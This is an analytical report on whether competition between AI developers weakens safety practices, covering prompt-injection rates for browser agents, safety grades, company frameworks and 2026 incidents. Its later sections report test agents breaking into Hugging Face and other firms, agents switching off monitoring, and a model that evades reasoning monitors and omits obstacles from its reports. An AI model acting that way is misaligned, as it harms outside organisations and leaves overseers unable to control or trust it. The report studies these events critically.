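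Anthropic gave two reasons for launching anyway. It considered browser agents inevitable because people do so much of their work in browsers. It also argued that internal tests couldn't reproduce the variety of real websites and attacks, so it needed real users' experience to improve the safeguards. It limited the launch to 1,000 users, which fits the second reason, and advised them not to use the agent on sites with financial, medical or other sensitive information.

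Competition probably played some part, since Perplexity and OpenAI already offered agents that could use a browser. But a company that only wanted to catch up would not have kept the product from nearly all its customers. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that attacks succeeded about 1% of the time against a newer model with better safeguards, and it opened the extension to all Max subscribers. The new test used an attacker that adapts to the agent, so the two results aren't directly comparable. At 1%, the yearly risk in the example above would be 11%, and Anthropic said the remaining risk was meaningful.

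The episode also shows why a competitor might prefer to publish nothing. Security researchers found several prompt-injection weaknesses in Perplexity's Comet in 2025. Perplexity had published research on defences, but Staufer and colleagues found no safety results for Comet. A customer who compared the two products would have seen an alarming 11.2% for Claude and no figure for Comet. Unless buyers treat a missing figure as a bad sign, the more open company risks losing sales to one whose product may be less safe.

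### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, grades companies on a wider range of safety practices. Seven researchers and governance experts judge each company on risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. They use public documents and the companies' survey answers, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. The table compares the institute's July 2025 grades with its July 2026 grades, which are taken from *AI 기업, 개발 매몰돼 안전은 후퇴* (Min, 2026).

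| Company | July 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C | C |
| Google DeepMind | C− | C |
| Meta | D | D+ |
| xAI | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F |

No company received an A in any category. The institute also criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping commitments to stop development at certain levels of risk, and warned that such changes pressure other companies to follow.

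But the overall grades of those four companies did not fall in a year when all of them expanded their work on agents. This is weak evidence against the idea that competition causes a general decline in safety practices. A letter grade combines many things, and a company could improve its whistleblowing policy while testing its agents less. The reviewers also finished before the Hugging Face incident and the launches of Muse and Dots.

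The low grades also need careful interpretation, because Mistral, xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba did not answer the survey and the reviewers had less information about them. Mistral objected that the index doesn't suit companies like itself that publish models for others to download and modify. The objection has some merit for monitoring after release, since a developer can't monitor a model that runs on someone else's computer, but less for testing before release, which matters more when the developer can't withdraw the model later.

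### Do faster launches come with less disclosure?

The launch table does not support a simple link between launching soon after a competitor and publishing less safety information. OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent one week after Comet and published a full system card. It also launched Dots three weeks after Muse and published some test findings. Comet came out 24 weeks after Operator with no published evaluation, and Meta had months to write one for Muse. Atlas best fits the critics' view, because it launched two weeks after Google's product without its own system card.

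Which company launched the agent explains more than the gap does. OpenAI made all three of those quick launches, and it has specialists who write cards regularly. The four agent-specific cards in the Index all came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which compete hardest to build frontier models. Many of the other developers face less pressure at the frontier but published less, probably because they have fewer safety specialists and rely on someone else's model. Comparing companies could therefore hide a real effect of competition within each one.

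Comparing launches by the same company would be better, but OpenAI has only four in the table, and they show no steady trend. The products also differ in risk. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) rates that agent's underlying model low for cybersecurity and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Six months later, in the *ChatGPT agent System Card*, OpenAI treated the new agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry, as a precaution, and activated stronger safeguards. OpenAI had more to report about ChatGPT agent, so a longer card wouldn't show that the company had become more open.

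Disclosure is also a poor measure of caution. In November 2026, OpenAI published a detailed card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which thezvi quotes at length in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The model was better than its predecessor at evading monitors of its written reasoning in some tests, and was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work. Both weaknesses matter in an agent that works unsupervised and then reports to the user. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing these results, but it released the model with these weaknesses.

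To test the critics' claim properly, researchers would need to know when each company finished designing an agent, how many hours people then spent testing it, which faults they found and which remained at launch. They could then compare launches that came soon after a rival's with other launches by the same company. AI companies have most of these records but rarely publish them.

Regulators may obtain some of this information for Muse. Meta agreed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme with the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, according to The Paypers' *Meta brings Muse AI agent to the UK with retail partners* (2026). In the week before the UK launch, Reuters reported that Muse had sent one message containing random bank balances. Most of the problems in that report apparently came from a single bug, which Meta has since fixed. If the scheme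 records when Meta learned of such faults, the regulator could see whether the company knew about them before launch.

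## What company safety rules say about rivals

Companies rarely announce that they have shortened a test to keep up with a competitor. But OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all publish safety frameworks, and each has described in writing how other developers may affect its own decisions. These passages concern the safeguards a company requires before it uses or releases a model. They are evidence of what each company has allowed itself to do, which may differ from what it has done.

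### OpenAI's clause

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three dangerous abilities: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. A model that makes an existing route to severe harm much easier counts as High, and OpenAI requires safeguards before releasing it. A model that opens up a new route to severe harm counts as Critical and needs safeguards during development too. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, makes recommendations that top management accepts or rejects.

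The clause on rivals applies if another developer builds or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" this, it may adjust the safeguards it requires for the same kind of ability. It must first judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

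OpenAI reasons that its safeguards prevent less harm once people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. Critics attacked the clause as soon as it appeared, and Fortune (2025) cited Max Tegmark, head of the Future of Life Institute, among them. The clause sets conditions that OpenAI must meet before it can copy a careless competitor, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them, and the effect of one company's safeguards on the overall risk is very hard to measure.

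A less noticed passage may matter more in practice. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are good enough, it considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models and any public evidence of how well those companies protect them. The three conditions don't apply to this ordinary review. A rival's weak safeguards could therefore change the outcome of a close decision without OpenAI using the clause. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, but may summarise or redact it.

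Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting its safety framework by 18 August 2026. By then OpenAI suspected that its Astra model had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, and another unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI also made a new kind of monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing those runs need, and OpenAI required it without waiting for its competitors to do the same.

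OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version of its framework, so it is unclear whether the clause will remain. The old clause presumably still applies, since OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still links to the April 2025 framework. In 2025 OpenAI expected to update its rules before any model became Critical. It rated Astra Critical on 1 September, and seems to have set out the safeguards for this first Critical model in an announcement about it instead of updating the rules first.

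### Anthropic's pause and its lead

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, "implicitly" required the company to pause training temporarily if its safeguards fell behind its models, according to wording quoted by PC Gamer. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) kept a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

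Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Whether Anthropic pauses when safeguards are missing now depends on whether it has a significant lead over its competitors. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund) describes the change as the policy's most significant update yet.

According to PC Gamer, Anthropic's main reason is that stopping alone achieves little while everyone else continues. Its leaders make a similar argument for competing at all.

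Defenders of the change add that the old promise was never absolute. Anthropic could always revise its policy, and it had warned in earlier versions that it might relax key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. Critics reply that the old text stated clearly when Anthropic would pause, so most readers took it as unconditional. The critics have the better case about how the promise looked from outside, since Anthropic could have put the condition next to the promise, as OpenAI did.

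The new condition also has a practical weakness. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, a leader can be careful only if it is comfortably ahead, and Anthropic has in effect made that prediction its policy. Suppose three companies with Anthropic's rule are within a few weeks of one another. None has a significant lead, so none has to pause, even if each would gladly stop as long as the other two did. The ranking of the best models changes so often that this is probably the normal situation. Anthropic also judges for itself whether it has a lead.

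In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, rivals slow down if one firm convincingly commits to caution. Anthropic's promise was never fully convincing because the company could revise it, but version 3.0 of its safety policy removed whatever effect the promise had on rivals.

Competition may not explain the whole rewrite. Two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed one of its thresholds for automating AI research. It added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it liked. A rule that requires action at a threshold works badly if nobody can tell whether a model has crossed it. This problem could explain why version 3.0 relies more on Risk Reports, which estimate the danger from all of Anthropic's deployed models. It doesn't explain why a pause should depend on Anthropic's lead.

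Anthropic had also loosened details of its safety rules before without mentioning rivals. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had finished some evaluations three days late, and it extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six to avoid rushed work. In May 2025 it narrowed one of its security standards to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders.

Later revisions did not restore the commitment to pause. Version 3.1, in April 2026, clarified that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, even if the policy doesn't require it. Version 3.2 is more useful to outsiders because it lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose Anthropic's board, request an external review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3, in May, changed the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons.

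### Google and risk that others already add

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which applies to Google DeepMind's models, warns that some of its safeguards would protect society only if all relevant organisations provided similar protection. Google DeepMind (2025) called security against model theft a "collective-action problem", meaning that everyone gains if all contribute but each gains little by contributing alone.

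When Google is deciding whether to release a model that could help people cause severe harm, its reviewers may consider what other public models can do and how strong their safeguards are. If a similar model has few safeguards, Google thinks releasing its own would probably add little risk.

This reasoning can mislead. Suppose two companies sell equally capable models with weak safeguards, and 110 criminals a year each use one of the models to carry out an attack. If only one company strengthened its safeguards, 100 of the criminals would use the other company's model and ten would give up. Each company could therefore accurately claim that its own weak safeguards add only ten attacks a year. But if both companies strengthened their safeguards, all 110 attacks would stop. Adding the two companies' figures together gives only 20 attacks, which leaves out the other 90.

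Google's security rules are also looser than OpenAI's clause in one respect. Google can accept protection against theft that at least matches what other developers apply to similar models, whereas OpenAI has to stay ahead of the rival whose conduct it cites. Google doesn't promise to tell the public when a rival's weak safeguards affected a decision. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent analysis, finds the latest version better overall but its governance section thin and its outside accountability limited.

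When Google assesses safeguards against a misaligned model, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, it does not list the safeguards on other companies' models as a factor. This makes sense because a criminal who can't use one model may switch to another, but an agent that damages its own company's systems does the same harm whatever rivals have released. Arguments based on what competitors already offer are therefore much weaker for accidents caused by agents than for deliberate misuse.

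### Meta's comparisons with other models

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, published in April 2026, has no clause that lets Meta lower its safeguards because a rival has weaker ones. But Meta does compare each new model with similar models, including those from other companies, to anticipate the new model's risks and choose safeguards.

One of Meta's methods for assessing danger would make the same model look safer as rivals released stronger ones. The method is an uplift study, which measures how much better people do at a harmful task with the new model than without it. Meta defines the comparison group as people who may use textbooks, the internet and existing AI models. Suppose 10% of beginners succeed without AI, 30% with a rival's model and 35% with Meta's. The study would find an uplift of five percentage points, compared with 25 if the comparison group had no AI.

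This doesn't affect all of Meta's tests. For several cyberattack scenarios, Meta asks whether AI makes an attack much cheaper or faster than without any frontier AI. It also compares models with human experts, whose abilities don't depend on what competitors have released.

Meta's 2026 framework is stricter than its first in some ways and looser in others. The first covered only models that Meta expected to match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a dangerous model could have been exempt because rivals had a better one. The new version also covers any model trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, however it compares with competitors' models. Meta also lowered the threshold for treating a model as high-risk. A model now has to "substantially contribute" to a catastrophic scenario, whereas previously it had to enable one that would otherwise be impossible.

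Meta's new framework set milder consequences for its two highest risk levels. It replaced "Stop" at the highest level with "Develop with Mitigations", and "Do not release" at the next level down with "Deploy with mitigations". Meta may proceed at either level if it can show that safeguards have reduced the risk enough. Meta (2026) called the new framework "more rigorous", which is fair for its scope and testing but less so for its response to bad results. At the highest level, Meta also limits its protection against theft to what is technically feasible and "commercially practicable", which allows for commercial pressure without mentioning rivals.

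### When safeguards ratchet down

Suppose two companies each have a rule that lets it match the other's safeguards. Company A scores 9 out of 10 for monitoring how people use its model and 5 for checking who its customers are. Company B's scores are reversed, so both companies total 14, and neither is careless.

If the companies may compare one safeguard at a time, A can cut its monitoring to 5 because B's is no better, and B can cut its customer checks to 5 because A's are no better. Both totals fall to 10. Customers of both companies are then less safe, even though each company followed its rules and measured the other accurately.

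The problem is worse because a company usually can't see a rival's safeguards directly and has to estimate them. Some estimates will be too low and others too high. If the company relaxes its own safeguards after a low estimate but has no duty to improve them after a high one, the errors don't cancel out. Over time, both companies' standards will tend to fall, even if neither intended to be less careful than the other.

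OpenAI's conditions would prevent much of this if it applied them strictly and compared each rival's protection as a whole. In the example, A could not claim that B lacked comparable safeguards, because their totals were equal. A would also have to confirm B's conduct rigorously, so it could not make cuts based on a guess. If B's total fell to 10, A could cut its own, but only to something above 10. B couldn't then use the same rule to go lower, because A would still be the more careful company.

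But requiring A to stay ahead of B doesn't stop A from lowering its safeguards when B does. If B later fell to 6 for its own commercial reasons, A could drop to just above 6, unless it judged that the cut would meaningfully increase the overall risk. The clause sets no fixed minimum and doesn't require A to restore its safeguards if B improves. A duty to restore them would make the reduction temporary, and a fixed minimum for all companies would halt the decline.

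Governments are better placed than companies to set minimum safeguards, because a law applies to competitors too. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document explaining how its practices fit California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice. These rules would stop companies from weakening their safeguards in response to one another only if regulators used them to require particular safeguards, and not just to check that each company follows a policy it can rewrite.

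### Agents and internal use

The frameworks mostly regulate dangerous abilities, whatever product they appear in. OpenAI applies its rules to every frontier model it plans to release and to any agent that substantially advances what AI can do, including important agents it uses only internally. An existing model can be reviewed again if it gains significant new features.

However, OpenAI counts harm as severe only if it kills or badly injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. An agent that sends a client's bank details to a stranger is far below that threshold. To make its agent as convenient as a rival's, a company could therefore remove an approval step without breaking its framework or needing to invoke any clause about rivals. Meta's framework goes a little further by including tests of prompt injection in common uses of agents.

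Internal use of models has already caused a dispute at OpenAI. Its Preparedness Framework calls for safeguards against misalignment when the company uses a model with High cyber ability internally on a large scale. The essay *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that cyber ability is the only category that triggers these safeguards and says the framework as a whole is not "much of a commitment".

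In February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported, safety experts claimed that OpenAI had failed to put these safeguards in place for GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model rated High for cyberattacks. OpenAI replied that it needed them only if a model could also operate independently for long periods, and said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown that ability.

The wording partly supports both sides. Independence appears in OpenAI's description of the risk, but not in the list of required safeguards beside it. By July, OpenAI's argument was harder to make, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face had reportedly worked on their own for days. The dispute also suggests that a company can relax a requirement by reading it narrowly, without mentioning a competitor.

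| | How rivals can affect decisions | Main limits | Agents | Internal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | May adjust its safeguards if a rival's are not comparable | Must confirm the facts, announce the change and stay more protective | Covers agents that substantially advance AI | Covers important internal agents and requires some safeguards |
| Anthropic | Ties a pause over missing safeguards to a significant lead | May still pause voluntarily; outside review of Risk Reports | Through the abilities of the model | Has a threshold for speeding up AI research |
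| Google | Counts less added risk if similar models have weak safeguards | Doesn't list this factor for safeguards against misalignment | Tests agency and the use of tools | Covers high-risk uses for misalignment and AI research |
| Meta | Compares its models with rivals' when assessing risk | Has to reduce high risks before release | Tests models with tools, including for prompt injection | Assesses the potential for catastrophic risk regularly |

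### Whether companies have used these clauses

As far as is known, none of the four companies has publicly announced that it weakened a safeguard or skipped a pause because of a rival's conduct. The lack of an announcement is the strongest evidence that this hasn't happened at OpenAI, which has promised to acknowledge any use of its clause. It is weak evidence for Google and Meta, which routinely compare their models with others when assessing risk, and these comparisons may never appear as a separate decision. Anthropic could also decide, without telling anyone, that it lacks a significant lead.

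OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some work in 2026, even though their rules allow them to take rivals into account. Internal reviews of individual releases would be better evidence of how competition affects safety decisions than the frameworks are. If OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group or Google's reviewers approved a model partly because a competitor's was already less safe, their records should name the competitor's model and the safeguard they would otherwise have required.

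## What employees and outside experts report

Employees sometimes see how a company actually responds to a less careful rival, whereas safety frameworks set out only what it may do. Outside experts have tried to estimate how dangerous the race is. Both groups mainly address whether rivals change a company's priorities (the first link) and whether safety work suffers (the third).

### A panel of 272 experts

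For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries to judge 24 risks from AI. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and read one another's anonymous ratings and reasons between rounds. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

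The experts rated the severity of only those risks they said they knew about. For each one, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses.

One of the risks was "competitive dynamics", a race between AI developers or states. It tied with dangerous AI capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks for the highest average severity, 3.49 out of 5. The experts put the chance of a resulting catastrophe at 16.6% if companies and governments carried on as before, and at about 7% if they took practical, cost-effective precautions. The estimate fell by nearly 60% with precautions, compared with a little over 40% for each of the other two risks. The experts therefore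 seem to have thought a race easier to control, although Saeri and colleagues left the precautions vague and the experts may have imagined different ones.

These ratings can't show that competition makes companies less careful, because the experts received a definition in which a race between companies increases "the risk they release unsafe and error-prone systems". The experts were estimating how much harm would follow.

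Only 68 of the experts said they knew about competitive dynamics, and people who study AI races probably worry about them more than others do. When all the experts picked their three greatest concerns, the most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks, at 26.8%, and competition was not in the top five. Only nine of the 227 experts who gave their type of employer worked at a frontier AI company, so the study mostly shows how outsiders see the race.

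The experts' written reasons differ sharply. One expected companies to release models that the companies themselves privately thought likely to do great harm, and compared them with carmakers and chemical companies. Another thought developers could easily reduce the competitive pressure among themselves, for instance by jointly owning an insurance company that set minimum standards and policed its members, but was less sure about competition between countries. A third revised their scores after reading the other comments. The Delphi method encourages such revisions, so the final ratings are not independent opinions.

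### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) reviews the research for governments, with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations. It concludes that companies that invest heavily in reducing risks may fall behind, and those that delay a model for more testing could lose customers to less cautious rivals. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but there is little evidence on how well these work in the long run.

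That passage's heading, "Competition intensifies speed-versus-safety trade-offs", is more definite than its text. Bengio and colleagues cite six earlier works on the trade-off but give no figures for how much companies have reduced testing. The previous edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), also described a strong incentive to cut corners, as the economic models do.

Agreement among these experts is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same people and ideas recur. At least six people who wrote the 2026 report also co-authored the Delphi study. Another co-author of the Delphi study, The Anh Han, worked on both the evolutionary race model and the 2026 racing experiment. Saeri and colleagues cite Armstrong's race model and Askell's analysis to support their claim that caution puts developers at a disadvantage. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also cites Han's model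 and experiment, but cautions that competition does not always reduce safety and that researchers have to establish its effects in each setting.

### Open letters from staff

In 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter known as "Right to Warn". They asked for protection from retaliation and complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns outside their companies, according to South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. Although this complaint wasn't about competition, it matters for judging later testimony. Someone who has signed such an agreement may have to describe a problem vaguely, and readers then can't tell how strong the evidence is.

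A much larger group published "Pacing the Frontier" on 28 July 2026, warning that AI development could speed up beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build technical and governance tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that they did not ask for a stop or a pause.

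A GitHub user saved a copy of the list that day (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). It has 1,134 signatories, of whom 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. Almost a quarter signed anonymously. Willison (2026) gives a later total of 1,324. Anthropic's signatories equal about a tenth of the roughly 5,300 employees reported in its prospectus. Google's are a much smaller share of its staff because the company is far larger.

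*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that senior executives also signed, including Amodei of Anthropic and Chen, Pachocki and Jain of OpenAI. They have considerable power over how fast their companies move, and they endorsed the claim that every company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. This is strong evidence for the first link, because they know first-hand what influences their decisions. The claim is also convenient for them, since it shifts much of the responsibility for slowing down to governments.

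The statement is about AI that automates AI research, not the sale of agents. The two are connected because companies use coding agents in their own research, but signing the statement does not mean objecting to any product launch.

### Resignations and accounts of daily work

Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI and Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026. In *AI safety shake-up*, Barrett (2026) described the people who left that week as researchers who had worked on safeguards and were now warning of risks. Jacob Coxon, who had signed "Pacing the Frontier", left Anthropic in September and warned that AI could kill all humans. NDTV reported that he left before his equity had vested.

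Resignations like these show that people with inside knowledge were worried. But an employee of a company with no competitors could also give a general warning about AI, so such a warning isn't evidence that a rival's product changed anything. Leike's 2024 complaint about a shortage of computing power was more informative, because he led the team that needed it.

In a May 2025 CNBC report, carried by NBC Los Angeles as *AI research takes a backseat to profits*, more than a dozen AI professionals described a shift from research to products. They said employees faced tighter deadlines and felt pressure not to fall behind. Some were former employees who had seen this directly. Some of the complaints about Meta came from FAIR, whose former staff also spoke to Fortune that spring. James White, chief technology officer of the security company CalypsoAI, said newer models were easier to trick into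 giving harmful answers. His company audits models from Meta, Google and OpenAI, so he could observe this himself, but he also has an interest in selling audits.

CNBC also reports that OpenAI released a model in April 2025 after some expert testers had said its behaviour felt "off", and that the company later wrote that this was "the wrong call". This admission is better evidence for the third link than most complaints, because the company confirms that it went ahead despite its testers' doubts, but it doesn't show that it did so because of a rival.

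### Security warnings at OpenAI

Some OpenAI employees have blamed competition for weak protection of the company's secrets. Five people familiar with the matter told Reuters, in a report carried by The Indian Express, that staff had taken security concerns to top leaders and the board, and that the concerns predated ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. Some employees concluded that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors such as Google and Anthropic than about security. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April 2026, made a similar claim under his own name, writing that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

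Many employees could see the weaknesses. OpenAI kept most of its code in one shared repository, and anyone with access could read technical details of projects they didn't work on. Three of the people said that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including the sandboxes in which researchers test new models. Employees often modified those tools without a security check. This matters for agents too, because a faulty sandbox can let an agent escape during a test.

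Later events support the claim that security was weak. The cybersecurity firm Hacktron AI said that in July 2026 three of its researchers broke into several employees' ChatGPT accounts with the help of an Anthropic model, then reached some of OpenAI's internal systems, including the shared code. OpenAI thanked them and said it had acted to make similar attacks less likely.

Motives are harder to establish, because an employee who meets executives can report what they decided but often has to guess why. Reuters' report also includes an explanation other than competition, which is that AI research grew out of universities and companies have kept some of that openness to attract staff and encourage new ideas. A company with that culture could have weak internal controls even without rivals. But the two explanations overlap, because companies want to attract staff partly to keep them from competitors.

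OpenAI's spokesperson, Elana Widmann, replied that the company invests heavily in security and that its recent actions showed the programme was working. OpenAI said it now reviews its internal tools regularly and keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate stores with strict access controls. One of Reuters' sources said that Thibault Sottiaux, a senior product executive, had reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to security infrastructure in August. If so, OpenAI made this change during an intense race, but only after its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

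### The November report on unreleased models

On 24 November 2026, Axios published an article based on accounts from more than two dozen people who knew about internal debates at OpenAI and Anthropic. Its reporter, Madison Mills, wrote in a post summarising the article that many employees believed the companies could no longer safely release their most powerful internal models. *Employees at OpenAI and Anthropic are panicking* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the post.

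According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, the insiders mainly worried that training with rewards can teach models to cheat on tests and that models increasingly hide their reasoning. Some thought the companies could fix these problems, while others wanted them to stop training new models. A company with no rivals would face both problems too, although it might feel freer to wait for a solution.

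Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models* reports that "multiple" employees also fear executives will put profit before safety, and felt that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. Axios did not name the employees or include an executive's response to that charge, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models*. The fear is a prediction about what executives will do, so it is weaker evidence than an account of executives having already cut a test short.

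An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back "even when it costs us". Anthropic had also delayed pretraining for a recent model to strengthen security, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Exame (2026) notes that neither company had announced a general halt, and that OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol a week earlier. Those were not the models under debate, so their release doesn't contradict OpenAI's statement.

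Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the industry, connects the report with agents more directly than the insiders did. He argues that much of the immediate danger comes from agents with internet access, and that companies should withdraw them until they have adequate safeguards. He also acknowledges that some of the alarm may be publicity.

### Who speaks, and what it costs them

Two dozen worried people may be a small minority. If 1% of Anthropic's employees wanted the company to stop training new models, that would be about 53 people, more than twice that number. Satisfied employees also have little reason to call a reporter. Interviews can therefore show that serious concern exists, but measuring how common it is would take a survey of randomly chosen staff. For some claims, the number of people hardly matters. If the three people who ran a test say that managers cut it short, their account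 is no weaker because thousands of colleagues never heard about it.

Anonymity lets employees speak without risking their jobs, but it also keeps readers from knowing what those employees were in a position to see. Named sources may lack first-hand knowledge too. In Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), Dan Shipper describes growing concern among researchers after the Hugging Face incident. He runs another company, Every, so he was describing other people's worries, and an unnamed tester could be a better witness.

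Employees who own shares in their company have a reason to stay quiet, because public alarm can lower the share price. IBTimes UK reports that Anthropic's shares fell below their offer price before the market opened on the day of the Axios article. Other news could have caused the fall. Criticism from employees who own shares is more credible because it goes against their financial interest. This is less true of warnings that a model is frighteningly powerful, which investors may see as good news. Former employees who now work for a competitor may benefit if their old employer looks careless.

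At least five other outlets retold the Axios article, but they relied on its sources and added no new witnesses to the internal debates, so their reports are not independent confirmation. Agreement is stronger evidence when it comes from people with different interests who learned of something separately. OpenAI's internal critics, the executives who signed "Pacing the Frontier" and Google's Sergey Brin, in his memo on agents, all describe pressure to keep up with rivals. Far fewer people can see whether that pressure has led a company to drop a safety test, and confidentiality agreements may prevent them from describing what they see.

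## Incidents, pauses and delayed releases in 2026

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that a model under test had broken into another organisation's computers. Some of the companies paused training, held back releases or moved engineers to security work. The breaches are evidence about the fourth link, whether less safety work leads to worse outcomes. The pauses could count against the critics' claim that competition leaves companies no choice, because if that were true, they should not be able to stop.

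### What failed during the tests

CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that two OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing them in an environment that should have had no internet connection. According to a later lawsuit described in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, about 700 agents took part over two and a half days.

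Hugging Face detected an intrusion into its systems before OpenAI did. About a week later, on 21 July, OpenAI announced that its own agents were responsible, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Hindustan Times reports that by then OpenAI had lost control of agents in a group of more than 1,200 for weeks.

Some Anthropic researchers at first took the breach as proof that their own company's approach was safer. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude had broken into three organisations during tests dating back to April. Its staff found the cases by reviewing 141,000 test runs. Hindustan Times attributes the break-ins to a set-up error by Anthropic and its testing partner, the start-up Irregular, that accidentally gave the test systems internet access. Anthropic disclosed another case in September.

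Meta disclosed on 5 August that its Muse model had broken into another company, and blamed a misconfiguration during a test by Irregular. Google acknowledged on 18 September that Gemini had got into three companies in May. KTVU reports that Google did so after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal. The public learned of those attacks about four months after they happened.

These breaches happened while companies were running tests, some of which were meant to measure how well a model could carry out cyberattacks. The isolation of the test systems and the monitoring of the agents inside them both failed. Isolation and monitoring need engineers and attention but don't appear in a list of completed evaluations. Critics of competition usually describe companies that skip or shorten safety tests, but in these cases running twice as many tests with the same set-up would probably have caused more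 breaches.

Anthropic's review shows how hard it is to monitor agents. If each of the three breaches took a single run, checking a random 1% of runs would have had about a 3% chance of finding any of them. Catching such cases quickly takes software that watches every run and people who respond to its alerts. Even that may not be enough. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

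Irregular was involved in both the Anthropic and the Meta cases, which suggests a cause that has little to do with competitive pressure. When rivals hire the same specialist, one bad configuration can affect several of them. The same mistake could have happened in a slower industry, although there might have been more time to find it.

### Whether haste caused the breaches

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November and called the Hugging Face attack the result of a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". The Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) also quotes his office's claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and chose to test them in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

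Bonta is a party to the case, and no court has ruled on it. METR, which examined the breach, analysed the agents' transcripts with OpenAI's permission. Transcripts can show how the agents behaved, but probably not why managers did not supervise them more closely.

OpenAI calls the attack a "warning shot" and accepts that capable agents can work around technical controls when proper safeguards are missing. Here it comes close to admitting that its safeguards fell short, but it does not say why. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, described the attack as "very weird and unprecedented", which supports the view that OpenAI could hardly have planned for it.

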